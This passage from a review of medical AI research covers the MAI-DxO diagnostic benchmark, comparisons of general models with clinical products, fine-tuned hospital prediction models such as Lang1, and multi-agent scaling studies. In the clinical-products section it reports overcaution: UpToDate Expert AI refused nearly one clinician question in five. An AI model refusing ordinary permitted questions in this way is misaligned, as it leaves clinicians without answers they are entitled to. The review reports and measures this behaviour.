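Costs fell much more than accuracy rose, and one case shows how costs could fall. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. With the short prompt, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 in total, and reached the wrong diagnosis. The panel considered poisoning in the first round and asked whether the patient had swallowed any sanitiser. The patient admitted it, a blood test confirmed the diagnosis, and the total cost was $795.

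The prompts also gave the two systems different goals. The short prompt told o3 to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, but didn't mention cost. The panel had one role for avoiding unnecessary expense. Adding one sentence to o3's prompt about avoiding costly tests might have produced some of the same savings.

The benchmark's pricing also makes a system that asks more questions and orders fewer tests look especially cheap. A system can ask any number of questions in a row for the same $300 visit fee, while every test adds to the bill. That may be realistic for a patient who can answer the questions, but it doesn't account for the doctor's time.

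The researchers kept the 56 newest cases hidden until they had finished designing MAI-DxO, and its advantages persisted on those cases. Most were newer than the models' training data, so memorised answers probably don't explain the results. However, the benchmark contains no healthy patients, so a system could do well on it and still diagnose serious diseases in people who don't have them.

Much of the publicity compared MAI-DxO with doctors. Twenty-one general physicians, working without search engines, colleagues or reference books, averaged 19.9% accuracy on the 56 newest cases. MAI-DxO was about four times as accurate, but so was o3 with the short prompt. The comparison with doctors is therefore no evidence that the panel was necessary.

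A follow-up appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the complex cases and 80% of a separate set from an emergency department. The emergency department result partly addresses the objection that journal cases are unusually difficult. Both tests were simulations, and neither measured whether patients did better.

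In *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, Yesil (2026) reports that the generalist physicians scored 22% to 36% and that trials are planned at the Mayo Clinic and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Yesil also attributes most of the system's performance to the underlying models but gives no figures for this. The 2025 results are consistent with this for o3, which scored 78.6% without the panel, but the panel contributed more for weaker models.

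### General models against products for doctors

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are commercial language-model products that answer clinicians' questions. Their developers promise better clinical performance through medical training or retrieval from medical sources. Vishwanath's team compared them with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

The general models had search switched on throughout, so the comparison did not test direct prompting. For the man who needs dabigatran, either kind of system might find the current drug label. The systems differed in their underlying models, the sources they could search and how they presented the answer.

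The comparison had three stages.

| Stage | Questions | Grading |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 500 in the style of the US medical licensing exam | Answer key |
| HealthBench | 500 single-message health questions from an OpenAI benchmark | Majority vote of the three general models |
| Real Clinical Queries | 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone had put to its internal GPT service | Twelve US clinicians, with three rating each answer |

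The general models led at every stage. The clinical queries provide the strongest evidence, because the questions had never been public and the clinicians didn't know which system had written each answer. They scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The comparison also included Google's AI Overview, the summary above ordinary search results.

| System | Average score | Refused to answer (%) | Problems noted in answers |
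|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3 | 19 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6 | 33 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3 | 52 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19 | 20 |

The last column comes from optional comments on low-scoring answers, excluding refusals. The team sorted these comments into categories afterwards, and one comment could describe several problems, so the counts are only a rough guide. Based on these counts, the two clinical products seem to have done worse for different reasons.

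UpToDate's main weakness may have been its refusals, since the answers it did give drew about as many complaints as those from GPT-5.2 and Claude. If every refusal received a 1 on all four measures, UpToDate's other answers averaged about 3.68, roughly level with Gemini's. If refusals were left out of the average, they explain none of the gap in average scores.

Refusing almost one question in five makes a reference tool much less useful, especially when other systems can answer most of those questions well, although a refusal may be better than a confident guess.

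OpenEvidence rarely refused to answer, but it scored 2.84 for clarity, the lowest of the six systems. Vishwanath's team concluded that its problem was communication more than knowledge, but raters also found gaps in its content. Of the 52 problems they noted, 15 concerned incomplete clinical content and 12 concerned missing safety information, while 13 concerned poor organisation.

### Safety and disagreement between raters

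The team found no significant difference between the six systems in harmful content or hallucinations, but a test of 100 questions could easily have missed a real difference. For example, a system that gives harmful answers to 1% of questions has a 37% chance of giving none in a test of that size. Missing safety information also came up more often in the comments on OpenEvidence and Google AI Overview than in those on the other systems.

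The clinicians often disagreed about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, ranged from 0.10 to 0.20 on the four scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The raters disagreed less than the low alpha suggests. Most disagreements were between neighbouring scores, and between 89% and 95% of ratings were within one point of each other. When most answers deserve a 3 or a 4, raters can all agree that an answer is acceptable and still produce a low alpha. Agreement was considerably higher when the team reduced the scores to acceptable or unacceptable.

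All 12 clinicians also ranked the general models above the clinical products overall. Averaging many ratings removes much of the random disagreement, so the gap between the two groups is more reliable than the score of any single answer. But averaging can't remove a preference that all the raters share. If doctors generally like a certain layout, a system that uses it could gain points from every rater. The 0.02 difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude is too small to matter.

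### What the reviewers disputed

The journal's published peer review file shows how much the study changed. The first version used older general models and only the two public benchmarks, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the sole grader on HealthBench. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had created the benchmark, supplied the grader and developed one of the leading models tested. Such a test might favour answers in the style OpenAI trains its models to produce.

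Vishwanath's team responded by adding the clinical queries and replacing GPT-4.1 as the judge with a vote of three models from different companies. The reviewer considered this an improvement but pointed out that the three judges were also among the models being compared. The team agreed to treat the clinicians' ratings as the main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

The reviewer also objected that the researchers had accessed the two kinds of system differently. They sent questions to the general models through programming interfaces, which let them control the settings, but typed questions into the clinical products' websites, which may add hidden instructions or limit the length of an answer. The team replied that the clinical products offered no programming interface and that doctors use them through the same websites.

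The reviewer suggested matching the length and format of the answers, but the team declined because presentation is part of each product. That makes sense for a hospital deciding which system to use, but it means a researcher studying whether medical specialisation helps can't separate the effect of the medical sources from the effects of the model and the website.

The team also tested the systems at different times on the two public benchmarks. It queried OpenEvidence in September 2025, UpToDate in November 2025 and the general models in February 2026, by which time the clinical products may have improved. For the clinical queries, the team tested the February 2026 versions of all the systems.

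Those queries may also be biased, because they came from clinicians who had chosen to ask a GPT service and so may include more of the questions that general models handle well. A doctor checking a drug dose, for example, might have gone straight to a reference product, and that question would not be in the collection. A sample of UpToDate searches could favour the clinical products for the same reason.

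The team also softened its conclusions about specialisation by removing a claim that the distinction between clinical and general models might become increasingly artificial, and by citing the Lang1 research as an opposing view. A second reviewer pointed to NOHARM, a clinical safety benchmark on which a specialised model narrowly beat the best general one. That reviewer also suggested that more frequent updates might explain part of general models' lead, and the team agreed that the ranking could change.

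The study didn't measure whether the citations supported the answers, which is one of the main reasons a doctor might choose a reference product. The oncology agent showed that irrelevant citations can be a serious problem even when most statements are correct. A product with slightly less polished answers could still save time if its sources were easier to trust.

To test whether a specialised medical library helps, researchers would need to run the same model with two sets of sources, for example GPT-5.2 once with UpToDate's library and once with the open web. Outside researchers can't do that while companies keep their products' models and retrieval systems private. UpToDate's owners could run the test, and could also try their current model with fewer refusals, to see whether the library or the product around it was lowering the score.

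## When does a small fine-tuned model beat a large general one?

General models beat two products for doctors on questions that were mostly about published medicine. Hospitals also need answers that no publication contains, such as which of today's patients will be back within a month. Small models trained on a hospital's own records have made such predictions much better than general models, but those given extra training in medicine have often done no better than ordinary models of the same size.

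### What fine-tuning changes

A model's answer depends on the text in its context and on its parameters, the numbers set during training. A prompt can add a definition, a rule or a few solved examples to the context, but it doesn't change the parameters. Fine-tuning changes them by having the model assign a probability to every possible answer for each training example, then adjusting the parameters to make the correct answer slightly more likely.

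With enough examples, fine-tuning can capture patterns that nobody could write down as instructions. Researchers at NYU Langone used 362,259 discharge notes to predict readmissions, each labeled with whether the patient came back within 30 days. Even cut to 512 tokens each, the notes total about 185 million tokens, far too many for a prompt.

The case for fine-tuning a narrow model is strongest when the task is to predict an outcome from local data, weaker when it is to sort text into fixed categories, and weakest when it is to answer questions about established knowledge.

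### Predicting what will happen to patients

The NYU Langone project is the most detailed test of local prediction. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Lang1, a family of models with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The models were first trained to predict the next token in text, a stage called pretraining that needs no labels. The text combined 80 billion tokens from the health system's notes with 627 billion tokens from the internet.

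The researchers then set five tasks based on 668,331 notes. One was to predict from a discharge note whether the patient would return within 30 days. The others were to predict death in hospital, length of stay, the burden of chronic illness, and whether an insurer would deny the claim. Most of the fine-tuning examples came from 2013 to 2021 and the test notes from 2024, so the models had to predict later events, as they would in practice.

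The scores are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For readmission, the AUROC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who came back than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't, with ties counting as half. Suppose two patients who came back had predicted risks of 60% and 30%, and three who didn't had 40%, 20% and 10%. There are six ways to pair a patient who came back with one who didn't, and the model ranks five of those pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

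Models given only the note and the question (zero-shot) scored between 36.6% and 71.7% on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, predicting death in hospital, the best model scored 94.2%. Lang1, a fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters, beat the best zero-shot score on every task, by 1.7 to 23.7 percentage points. A revision with the same title (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives averages over the five tasks.

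| Model | Parameters | Training on the tasks | Mean AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1-1B | 1 billion | Fine-tuned | 85.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama | 70 billion | Fine-tuned | 80.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | None | 72.5 |
| GPT-4o | Not published | None | 59.5 |

GPT-4o's score is probably too low. The researchers couldn't see its probabilities, so they asked each question ten times and counted the answers. That allows only 11 risk levels and produces many ties. DeepSeek R1 is a fairer comparison, but it dates from early 2025, and the researchers tested no general model from 2026.

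DeepSeek R1 came within two points of Lang1 at predicting deaths. Jiang and colleagues suggest that published medical literature covers the warning signs of death well, while insurance denials and readmissions depend more on facts that rarely appear on the internet.

AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Halving every patient's predicted risk would leave it unchanged, so a high score doesn't mean a model predicts the right number of readmissions. The researchers checked this separately and found that Lang1's probabilities were close to the actual rates.

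A model with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms when the outcome is rare. In the 2024 notes, 1.8% of patients died. A model with an AUROC of 95% might flag 90% of those who die and 15% of those who survive. Among 10,000 patients, it would flag about 160 who die and 1,470 who survive. For rare outcomes, *GLoC-EHR* (2026), a study of predictions from health records, recommends AUPRC, which accounts for the share of flagged patients who have the outcome.

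### Clinical text or labelled outcomes?

Unlike the prompted models, Lang1 had trained on both the hospital's notes and its labelled outcomes. To separate the effects of the notes and the labels, Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a general model of the same size from Meta, on the same labels. The table shows AUROCs for models fine-tuned on one task at a time.

| Task | Llama, before (%) | Llama, fine-tuned (%) | Lang1, before (%) | Lang1, fine-tuned (%) |
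|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 56 | 72 | 48 | 77 |
| Death in hospital | 62 | 95 | 56 | 96 |
| Length of stay | 49 | 73 | 55 | 77 |
| Chronic illness | 52 | 88 | 54 | 90 |
| Insurance denial | 38 | 85 | 43 | 87 |
| Mean | 51 | 83 | 51 | 85 |

Fine-tuning raised the general model's mean score by about 31 points, and clinical pretraining added only about three more. Before fine-tuning, Lang1 was no better than guessing on average, even though it had been trained on 20 years of the hospital's notes.

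The 2026 revision reports a much larger gap between the two fine-tuned models, with Lang1 at 85.2% and Llama at 72.4%. The Llama figure appears to come from one model trained on all five tasks, while the Lang1 figure matches the result from training a separate model for each task. Joint training lowered Llama's mean by 10.4 points and Lang1's by 0.4. Clinical pretraining may therefore help much more when a hospital wants a single model for everything than when it trains one for each task.

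To fit the 70-billion-parameter model into memory, the researchers used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. That model averaged 80.5%, while the small Llama, which had all its parameters trained, averaged 83%. The training method may therefore partly explain why Lang1 beat a model 70 times its size.

Clinical pretraining helps most when labels are scarce. With only 100 labelled discharge notes, Lang1 scored 17.9 points higher than a Llama model trained further on biomedical publications. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) found that removing pretraining on health records lowered AUROC on all four of its hospital tasks. General language knowledge mattered too. When the researchers replaced verbal descriptions of medical events with codes, the AUROC for predicting deaths in intensive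 care fell from 88.7% to 77.2%.

A good local predictor can be very small. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* introduced NYUTron, Lang1's predecessor, in 2023. NYUTron has about 109 million parameters, and its average AUROC is only slightly below Lang1's, but each task needs a separate model.

The predictor can also be something other than a language model. *One Loss to Rule Them All* (2026) tested XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, on patients at a large urban medical centre. XGBoost scored 73.2% on predicting readmission, against 78.4% for the best model pretrained on health records, but it slightly outperformed all the pretrained models at predicting strokes. A hospital that compares a fine-tuned language model only with a chatbot could miss a cheaper option.

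Similarly, the chemistry-trained ChemDFM-R predicted reactions far better than GPT-5.6-Luna did. But specialised training doesn't guarantee accuracy. Most of ChemToolAgent's errors on specialised tasks came from wrong predictions by neural networks.

### Assigning labels

Hospitals and registries also need to sort many documents into fixed categories. The answer is in the text, but the model has to apply the categories the way the organisation does.

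*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) compared fine-tuned models with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model prompted with instructions and examples. Two clinical models with 345 million parameters beat GPT-3 on all three tasks once they had trained on all the available labels. The gap was widest in classifying what kind of follow-up, if any, each sentence of a discharge summary contained. One of the small models had an F1 score of 0.81 on this task, and GPT-3 had 0.15. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false labels.

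The labelling conventions made this task especially hard for GPT-3. If an important instruction followed the heading "Discharge Instructions:", the heading got the same label as the instruction. Fine-tuning could teach this convention through examples. A longer prompt that explained the rules might have closed some of the gap.

Newer studies also support fine-tuning for labelling. Gondara and Sayle (2025), in *Small or Large?*, used pathology reports from the British Columbia Cancer Registry. A large model beat the small ones when none had task-specific training, but consistently lost to them after they were fine-tuned. *MOSAIC* (2025) found that, on radiology reports, fine-tuning made scores higher and less variable.

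Such studies often compare fine-tuned models with weak general models, which makes fine-tuning look better. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) reports a best zero-shot F1 of only 0.22 for sorting English notes into six categories, but the prompted models included Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, which were small and old by 2026. A current general model given clear definitions and a few examples would be a much better test. Software can also restrict a model's output to a list of permitted labels, so fine-tuning is no longer needed just to get the format right.

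### Answering medical questions

Specialised training has a much weaker record on knowledge questions. In *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested nine general and eight medical models small enough for a hospital to run itself. They used two sets of medical exam questions, MedMCQA and MedQA, and a set of questions about research abstracts, PubMedQA. The most useful comparison is between the general model Llama-3-8B and two medical versions of it.

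| Model | MedMCQA (%) | MedQA (%) | PubMedQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 57.5 | 59.7 | 74.8 |
| Medical-Llama-3-8B | 53.7 | 57.2 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-MedQA | 49.4 | 54.6 | 70.0 |

Both medical versions did worse on all three tests. The best model overall was Microsoft's Phi3-small, a general model, with 60.4%, 63.9% and 77.6%.

The wider comparison between nine general and eight medical models is less informative. Four of the medical models were designed to summarise, simplify or tag text, and all four scored close to 25% on MedQA, the score expected from guessing. Gemma-2-9B, a general model from Google, also scored only 28.2%, which probably reflects a fault in the set-up. None of the tests used real emergency patients.

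*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a stricter comparison. It tested medical models against the general models they were adapted from, choosing the best prompt for each model separately. Most of the medical language models had no consistent advantage. A related paper, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), found that choosing a prompt to suit only the medical model can substantially exaggerate its gains.

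These results are compatible with Lang1's success. General models have already trained on large amounts of public medical text, so more of it may add little, and further training can damage other abilities. NYU Langone's outcomes, by contrast, were new information. Even in 2023, one of the small clinical models that beat GPT-3 at reading notes scored 10 points lower on the US medical licensing exam than PubMedGPT, a larger model trained on research papers.

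### Training a small model to choose tools

A small model can also handle one step inside a larger system. An agent with thousands of tools can't fit all their descriptions in its context, so it has to find the right tools first. Zhou, Magesh and colleagues from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University trained models for this step alone in *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (2026).

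The model first splits a request into parts, so a request for a flight and a hotel becomes two searches. For each part, a search program returns up to 15 tools, and the model picks one. The model was fine-tuned on examples written by Llama-4-Maverick, Meta's 402-billion-parameter general model. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

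The score for a plan combined two quantities:

precision = parts that found a needed tool / all parts

recall = sum of (1 / rank of each needed tool found) / number of needed tools

Suppose a request needs two tools and the plan has three parts. One part's search ranks a needed tool first, another's ranks the other needed tool second, and the third part is redundant. Precision is 2/3 and recall is (1 + 1/2) / 2 = 0.75. Training used their harmonic mean, here 0.71, so it discouraged both redundant parts and vague searches.

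The test had 2,124 requests and counted an answer as correct only if it contained exactly the right set of tools.

| Model | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick, best of four prompted methods | 30.6 |
| Llama-4-Maverick, same method as the small models | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on examples | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning as well | 41.5 |
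| Qwen3-1.7B, with both kinds of training | 37.6 |

Maverick was a weak model to compare against in October 2026. Meta had released it 18 months earlier, and even the untrained Qwen3-8B beat it when both used the same method. Zhou and colleagues tested neither Claude nor ChatGPT, though they note that existing systems use them for this job. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026), from the same month, used GPT-5.6 to write its test requests.

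The answer key may also have favoured the trained models. The researchers used Maverick to help decide which tools counted as necessary, and applied the same filtering to the training and test data. The Qwen models could learn the resulting conventions from thousands of examples, while Maverick had only a few in its prompt. The experiment is good evidence that a small model can outperform its teacher on a narrow task, but a current general model might still have outperformed the small ones.

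The trained models also beat Maverick on three of four other tool collections without retraining. On the fourth, TaskBench, Maverick scored 80.6% against 72.8%. Even the best small model chose the wrong set for almost three in five requests in the main test. The method assumes that no part of a request needs another part's result, but in the dosing problem the dose depends on the clearance.

### What a narrow model costs to keep

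Fine-tuning first requires labelled data. Hospital records show who came back, so readmission labels are easy to get, but an expert may have to read each pathology report to sort it. The number of labelled examples needed can be small. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs on Small Medical Datasets* (2025), 200 were enough for a small model to beat a much larger one that had not been fine-tuned at classification. With only 49 question-and-answer pairs on radiology reports, however, the small clinical models of 2023 performed worse than GPT-3.

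Pretraining the 1-billion-parameter Lang1 took about 30 days on 64 high-end processors and cost roughly $180,000 at cloud prices, excluding staff and preparation of the records. Based on the single-task results, a hospital could avoid this expense by fine-tuning an existing general model, but would lose about three points of AUROC.

A small model can recover some of its cost by being cheaper to run. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, and using the model takes about two. If a small model with *S* parameters trains on *T* tokens, it becomes cheaper overall than an existing larger model with *L* parameters after processing roughly

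3 × *S* × *T* / (*L* − *S*) tokens

*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* applied a fuller version of this formula to models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters that performed about equally well. The break-even point was about 40 billion tokens, which is roughly two and a half years of notes at a large health system if the model reads each note once. Using the model for several tasks would shorten that time.

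Local practice also changes, and a hospital may need to fine-tune again when its staff start writing notes differently. Lang1's readmission predictions became less accurate on test notes written further from the training period. New labels take at least 30 days to arrive for readmissions, and longer for insurance claims that go to appeal. If staff use the predictions to prevent readmissions, the new labels will also reflect those interventions, which makes retraining harder.

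Lang1 predicted readmissions in Boston almost as well after fine-tuning on New York labels (66.4%) as after fine-tuning on Boston's own (67.7%). Both scores are well below its 77% in New York, so differences in the patients, notes or amount of data probably mattered more than the lack of local labels.

Training a model for one task can make it worse at another. After fine-tuning on insurance denials alone, Lang1's AUROC for predicting deaths fell from 56% to 30%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Joint training avoided this, but it requires labels for every task.

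Privacy can justify a narrow model even when a general one is more accurate. Wang and colleagues point out that Alberta's health service told staff in 2023 not to put confidential information into unapproved AI programs. A small model can run on a hospital's own computers. However, a model trained on patient records may retain sensitive details, so it needs protection too.

A new general model may also outperform a narrow one before the narrow model has recouped its cost. That risk is highest for medical knowledge, where general models already do as well as narrow models of the same size, or better. It is lower for predicting a hospital's own patient outcomes, because a new general model won't have been trained on them. But the hospital could fine-tune the new model on the same labels, so its labelled records may stay useful for longer than Lang1 does.

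## Do several agents do better than one agent with the same tools?

A hospital with a calculator, drug database and readmission model must still decide how many agents should operate them. One agent could read the 70-year-old man's record, compute his clearance and check his medicines, or a separate agent could do each job. Multiple agents often do better in comparisons because they also do more computation. In the MAI-DxO study, for instance, the only version significantly more accurate than a single run of o3 combined several panels.

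The broadest attempt at an even comparison is the scaling study by Kim and colleagues. The first version, from December 2025, covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements on four benchmarks, for a total of 180 configurations. A 2026 revision added two benchmarks, raising the total to 260. Within each benchmark, every arrangement had the same tools and task instructions.

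### Five ways to arrange agents

| Arrangement | How it works | Limit on steps | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent plans, calls tools and answers | 10 | 7.2 |
| Independent | Three agents work alone, and a final step combines their answers | Not stated | 11.4 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator directs three agents and reviews what they return | 3 per agent in each of 5 rounds | 27.7 |
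| Decentralised | Three agents exchange messages directly and settle on an answer | 3 per agent in each of 3 rounds | 26.1 |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs the agents, which also send each other some messages | Not stated | 44.3 |

Three independent agents would each work out a dose for the 70-year-old man without seeing what the others had done. An orchestrator could instead have one agent search his record and another search the interaction database, then check that their findings are consistent. In the decentralised arrangement, an agent that had missed the dronedarone could get this information from another.

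The independent team is a control. Its three agents do not communicate, so a gain that appears only in the other teams probably comes from the messages or the orchestrator.

### Gains in finance and losses in planning

The table gives a single agent's average success rate on each benchmark, then the relative change from that rate for the best and worst teams. For example, +80.8% on Finance Agent means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

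| Benchmark | Single agent (%) | Best team | Change | Worst team | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | Centralised | +80.8% | Independent | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | Decentralised | +9.2% | Independent | −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9 | Decentralised | +5.6% | Independent | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | Independent | +1.7% | Centralised | −19.2% |
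| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2 | Hybrid | −2.1% | Independent | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8 | Hybrid | −39% | Independent | −70% |

Across all six benchmarks, teams scored an average of 0.3% lower than a single agent. Two results were far from that average, which Kim and colleagues explain by whether the task divides into independent parts. In one finance example, one agent analysed the news, another read company filings, a third assessed the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In PlanCraft, an agent crafts an item from a limited stock of materials. Every action changes the stock, so the agent can't plan the fifth action without knowing the result of the fourth.

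This explanation makes sense, but it rests mainly on one benchmark at each extreme. The paper also gives each benchmark a complexity score, and Finance Agent and PlanCraft score almost the same, at 0.407 and 0.419. The score is partly based on how much teams had hurt performance on that benchmark, so it can't independently predict where teams will do badly.

On Finance Agent, the independent team improved on the single agent by 57%, about 70% of the best team's gain, even though its agents never communicated. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making three attempts. The benchmark grades answers against a list of points written by experts, and three combined answers may cover more of those points than one.

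### How equal were the budgets?

Kim and colleagues write that they matched total reasoning tokens across all the arrangements, at an average of 4,800 per trial. Other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile with this. A single agent could take 10 steps, while the three agents in a centralised team could take up to 45 in total (3 agents × 3 steps × 5 rounds), not counting the orchestrator's.

The paper also reports 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent and 21.5 for the centralised team. Their average success rates were nearly identical, at 46.6% and 46.3%, so the centralised team seems to have used about three times as many tokens by this count. This may be because the token matching left out some of the text that agents read or exchanged.

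If the teams did use more computation, their losses on PlanCraft look even worse, and their gains on Finance Agent may be partly due to the extra computation rather than teamwork. Running a single finance agent with a limit of 45 steps would help to show how much each contributed.

### The 45% threshold

The paper's best-known practical rule is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. It comes from a regression, a formula fitted to the results to predict a configuration's success rate. The inputs include the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and the single agent's score. Leaving aside the smaller terms, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

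0.040 − 0.236 × *P*

where *P* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The expression reaches zero at a *P* of 0.17, which the paper converts to a success rate of about 45%.

This threshold is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if 0.236 were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average score to 0.66 above it.

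It is also unclear whether the effect is real. The 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark tend to be similar, so they provide less evidence than 260 independent results would. The regression also tests 19 effects. If none were real, 19 independent tests at the usual 5% level would have a 62% chance of producing at least one false positive. The revision corrects for each problem separately.

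| Effect on the success rate | *p*-value, uncorrected | *p*-value, allowing for shared benchmarks | Significant after allowing for 19 tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent's score | 0.001 | 0.004 | Yes |
| Number of tools | Below 0.001 | 0.172 | Yes |
| Efficiency combined with number of tools | 0.002 | 0.205 | Yes |
| Error amplification combined with single agent's score | 0.022 | 0.030 | No |
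| Number of agents combined with single agent's score | 0.004 | 0.105 | No |

Only the first effect survives both corrections. The paper presents this as confirmation of the threshold, but the effect is positive, meaning that systems of all kinds do better on tasks where a single agent does well, as one would expect. The claim that extra agents become harmful depends on the last row, which survives neither correction.

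Kim and colleagues also tested the threshold on the two added benchmarks and report that it matched the results for 94% of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The published scores cover 18 combinations, with nine models on each benchmark. Averaging the four teams' scores shows the same pattern, but more weakly. The teams' average was lower than the single agent's score in all nine cases where the single agent solved at least 45% of the tasks, and higher in six of the nine where it solved fewer.

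Luck alone would produce some of this pattern. Each score is based on only 20 tasks and has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. A single agent that gets lucky is more likely to score above the threshold and is also harder for the teams to beat. A team probably does have less to add when one agent already succeeds most of the time, but 45% is too uncertain to use as a cutoff.

### How well does the formula predict?

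To test the formula, Kim and colleagues repeatedly fitted it to four-fifths of the configurations and predicted the other fifth. They measured the fit with

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the formula) / (squared errors from always guessing the average)

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. The revised formula scored 0.373, so its squared errors were 37.3% smaller than those from guessing the average. The score varied widely across the five tests, with a standard deviation of 0.170.

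A much simpler formula, using only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, scored 0.360, so measuring how the agents coordinated added very little. The paper also reports AIC, a score that penalises unnecessary complexity and is better when lower. The full formula's AIC was −236.3, worse than the simple formula's −238.8, although the paper describes the full formula's AIC as the best.

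The formula doesn't clearly show which features of coordination matter, because the team gave each of the five arrangements a single value for overhead, message density, redundancy, efficiency and error amplification. These measures therefore all change together, and a regression can't easily separate their effects.

Most of these findings weakened between the two versions.

| | First version | Revision |
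|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 4 | 6 |
| Configurations | 180 | 260 |
| R² on held-out configurations | 0.513 | 0.373 |
| Strength of the effect behind the 45% threshold | −0.408 | −0.236 |
| Strength of the effect of inefficiency on tasks with many tools | −0.330 | −0.096 |
| Average change from using a team | −3.5% | −0.3% |

The first version also reported an R² of 0.89 for predicting results on a benchmark that wasn't used to fit the formula. The revision says that it is difficult to predict absolute success rates on a new benchmark.

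Both versions report that the formula correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. It did worse on BrowseComp-Plus with three models newer than those in the main study, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three, but it was best for none. Teams can still help these newer models. The best teams scored 48% to 50%, compared with 45% for GPT-5.2 alone, 36% for Gemini 3 Pro alone and 34% for Gemini 3 Flash alone.

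### What "17.2 times" measures

According to the first version's abstract, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while centralised coordination limits this to 4.4 times. These figures can't be ratios of failed tasks, because a single agent failed 53.4% of the time on average, and a team that failed every task would have only 1.9 times as many failures. Based on the average success rates, independent teams failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent, and centralised teams 1.01 times as often.

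The first version defined amplification as the relative probability of failure. The revision calls the same figures "trace-level" estimates, based on the tokens in logs of the agents' work, and distinguishes them from a ratio for whole tasks. The two can differ because an agent can write many mistaken statements in a log and still complete the task, or fail because of one.

The paper's own count of factual errors shows much smaller differences. Teams that could check each other's work made 22.7% fewer such errors than a single agent on average, and independent teams made 4.6% more. Amplification on its own had no significant effect on success in the regression (*p* = 0.658). Having an orchestrator review the agents' work may well catch mistakes, but it is unlikely to cut failures by a factor of four.

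### Equal reasoning budgets without tools

Tran and Kiela tested the effect of dividing only the reasoning among agents. They gave the models no tools and asked questions that require linking several facts. Each team shared the same total limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning, that a single model had to itself.

In theory, the data processing inequality favours a single model over several agents, as long as the single model makes full use of its context. But the inequality compares the best possible answers however much computation they take, so it doesn't account for token budgets. Experiments are needed to show whether a single model makes better use of 500 tokens than several agents do.

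The study tested five team designs. In the sequential design, a planner divides the question into ordered steps, workers handle one step each in turn, and a final model call combines their results. In the debate design, two models answer independently and criticise each other before a final call chooses an answer. Of the other three designs, one splits the question into parallel subtasks, one gives the models different roles, and one chooses among several independent answers. The table shows accuracy with 500 thinking tokens on FRAMES and on the four-step questions from MuSiQue.

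| Model and questions | Single (%) | Sequential team (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, FRAMES | 24.0 | 22.3 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, MuSiQue | 25.0 | 22.6 | 22.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, FRAMES | 42.7 | 39.6 | 39.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, MuSiQue | 38.3 | 33.2 | 32.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FRAMES | 48.7 | 49.4 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MuSiQue | 34.0 | 28.7 | 32.9 |
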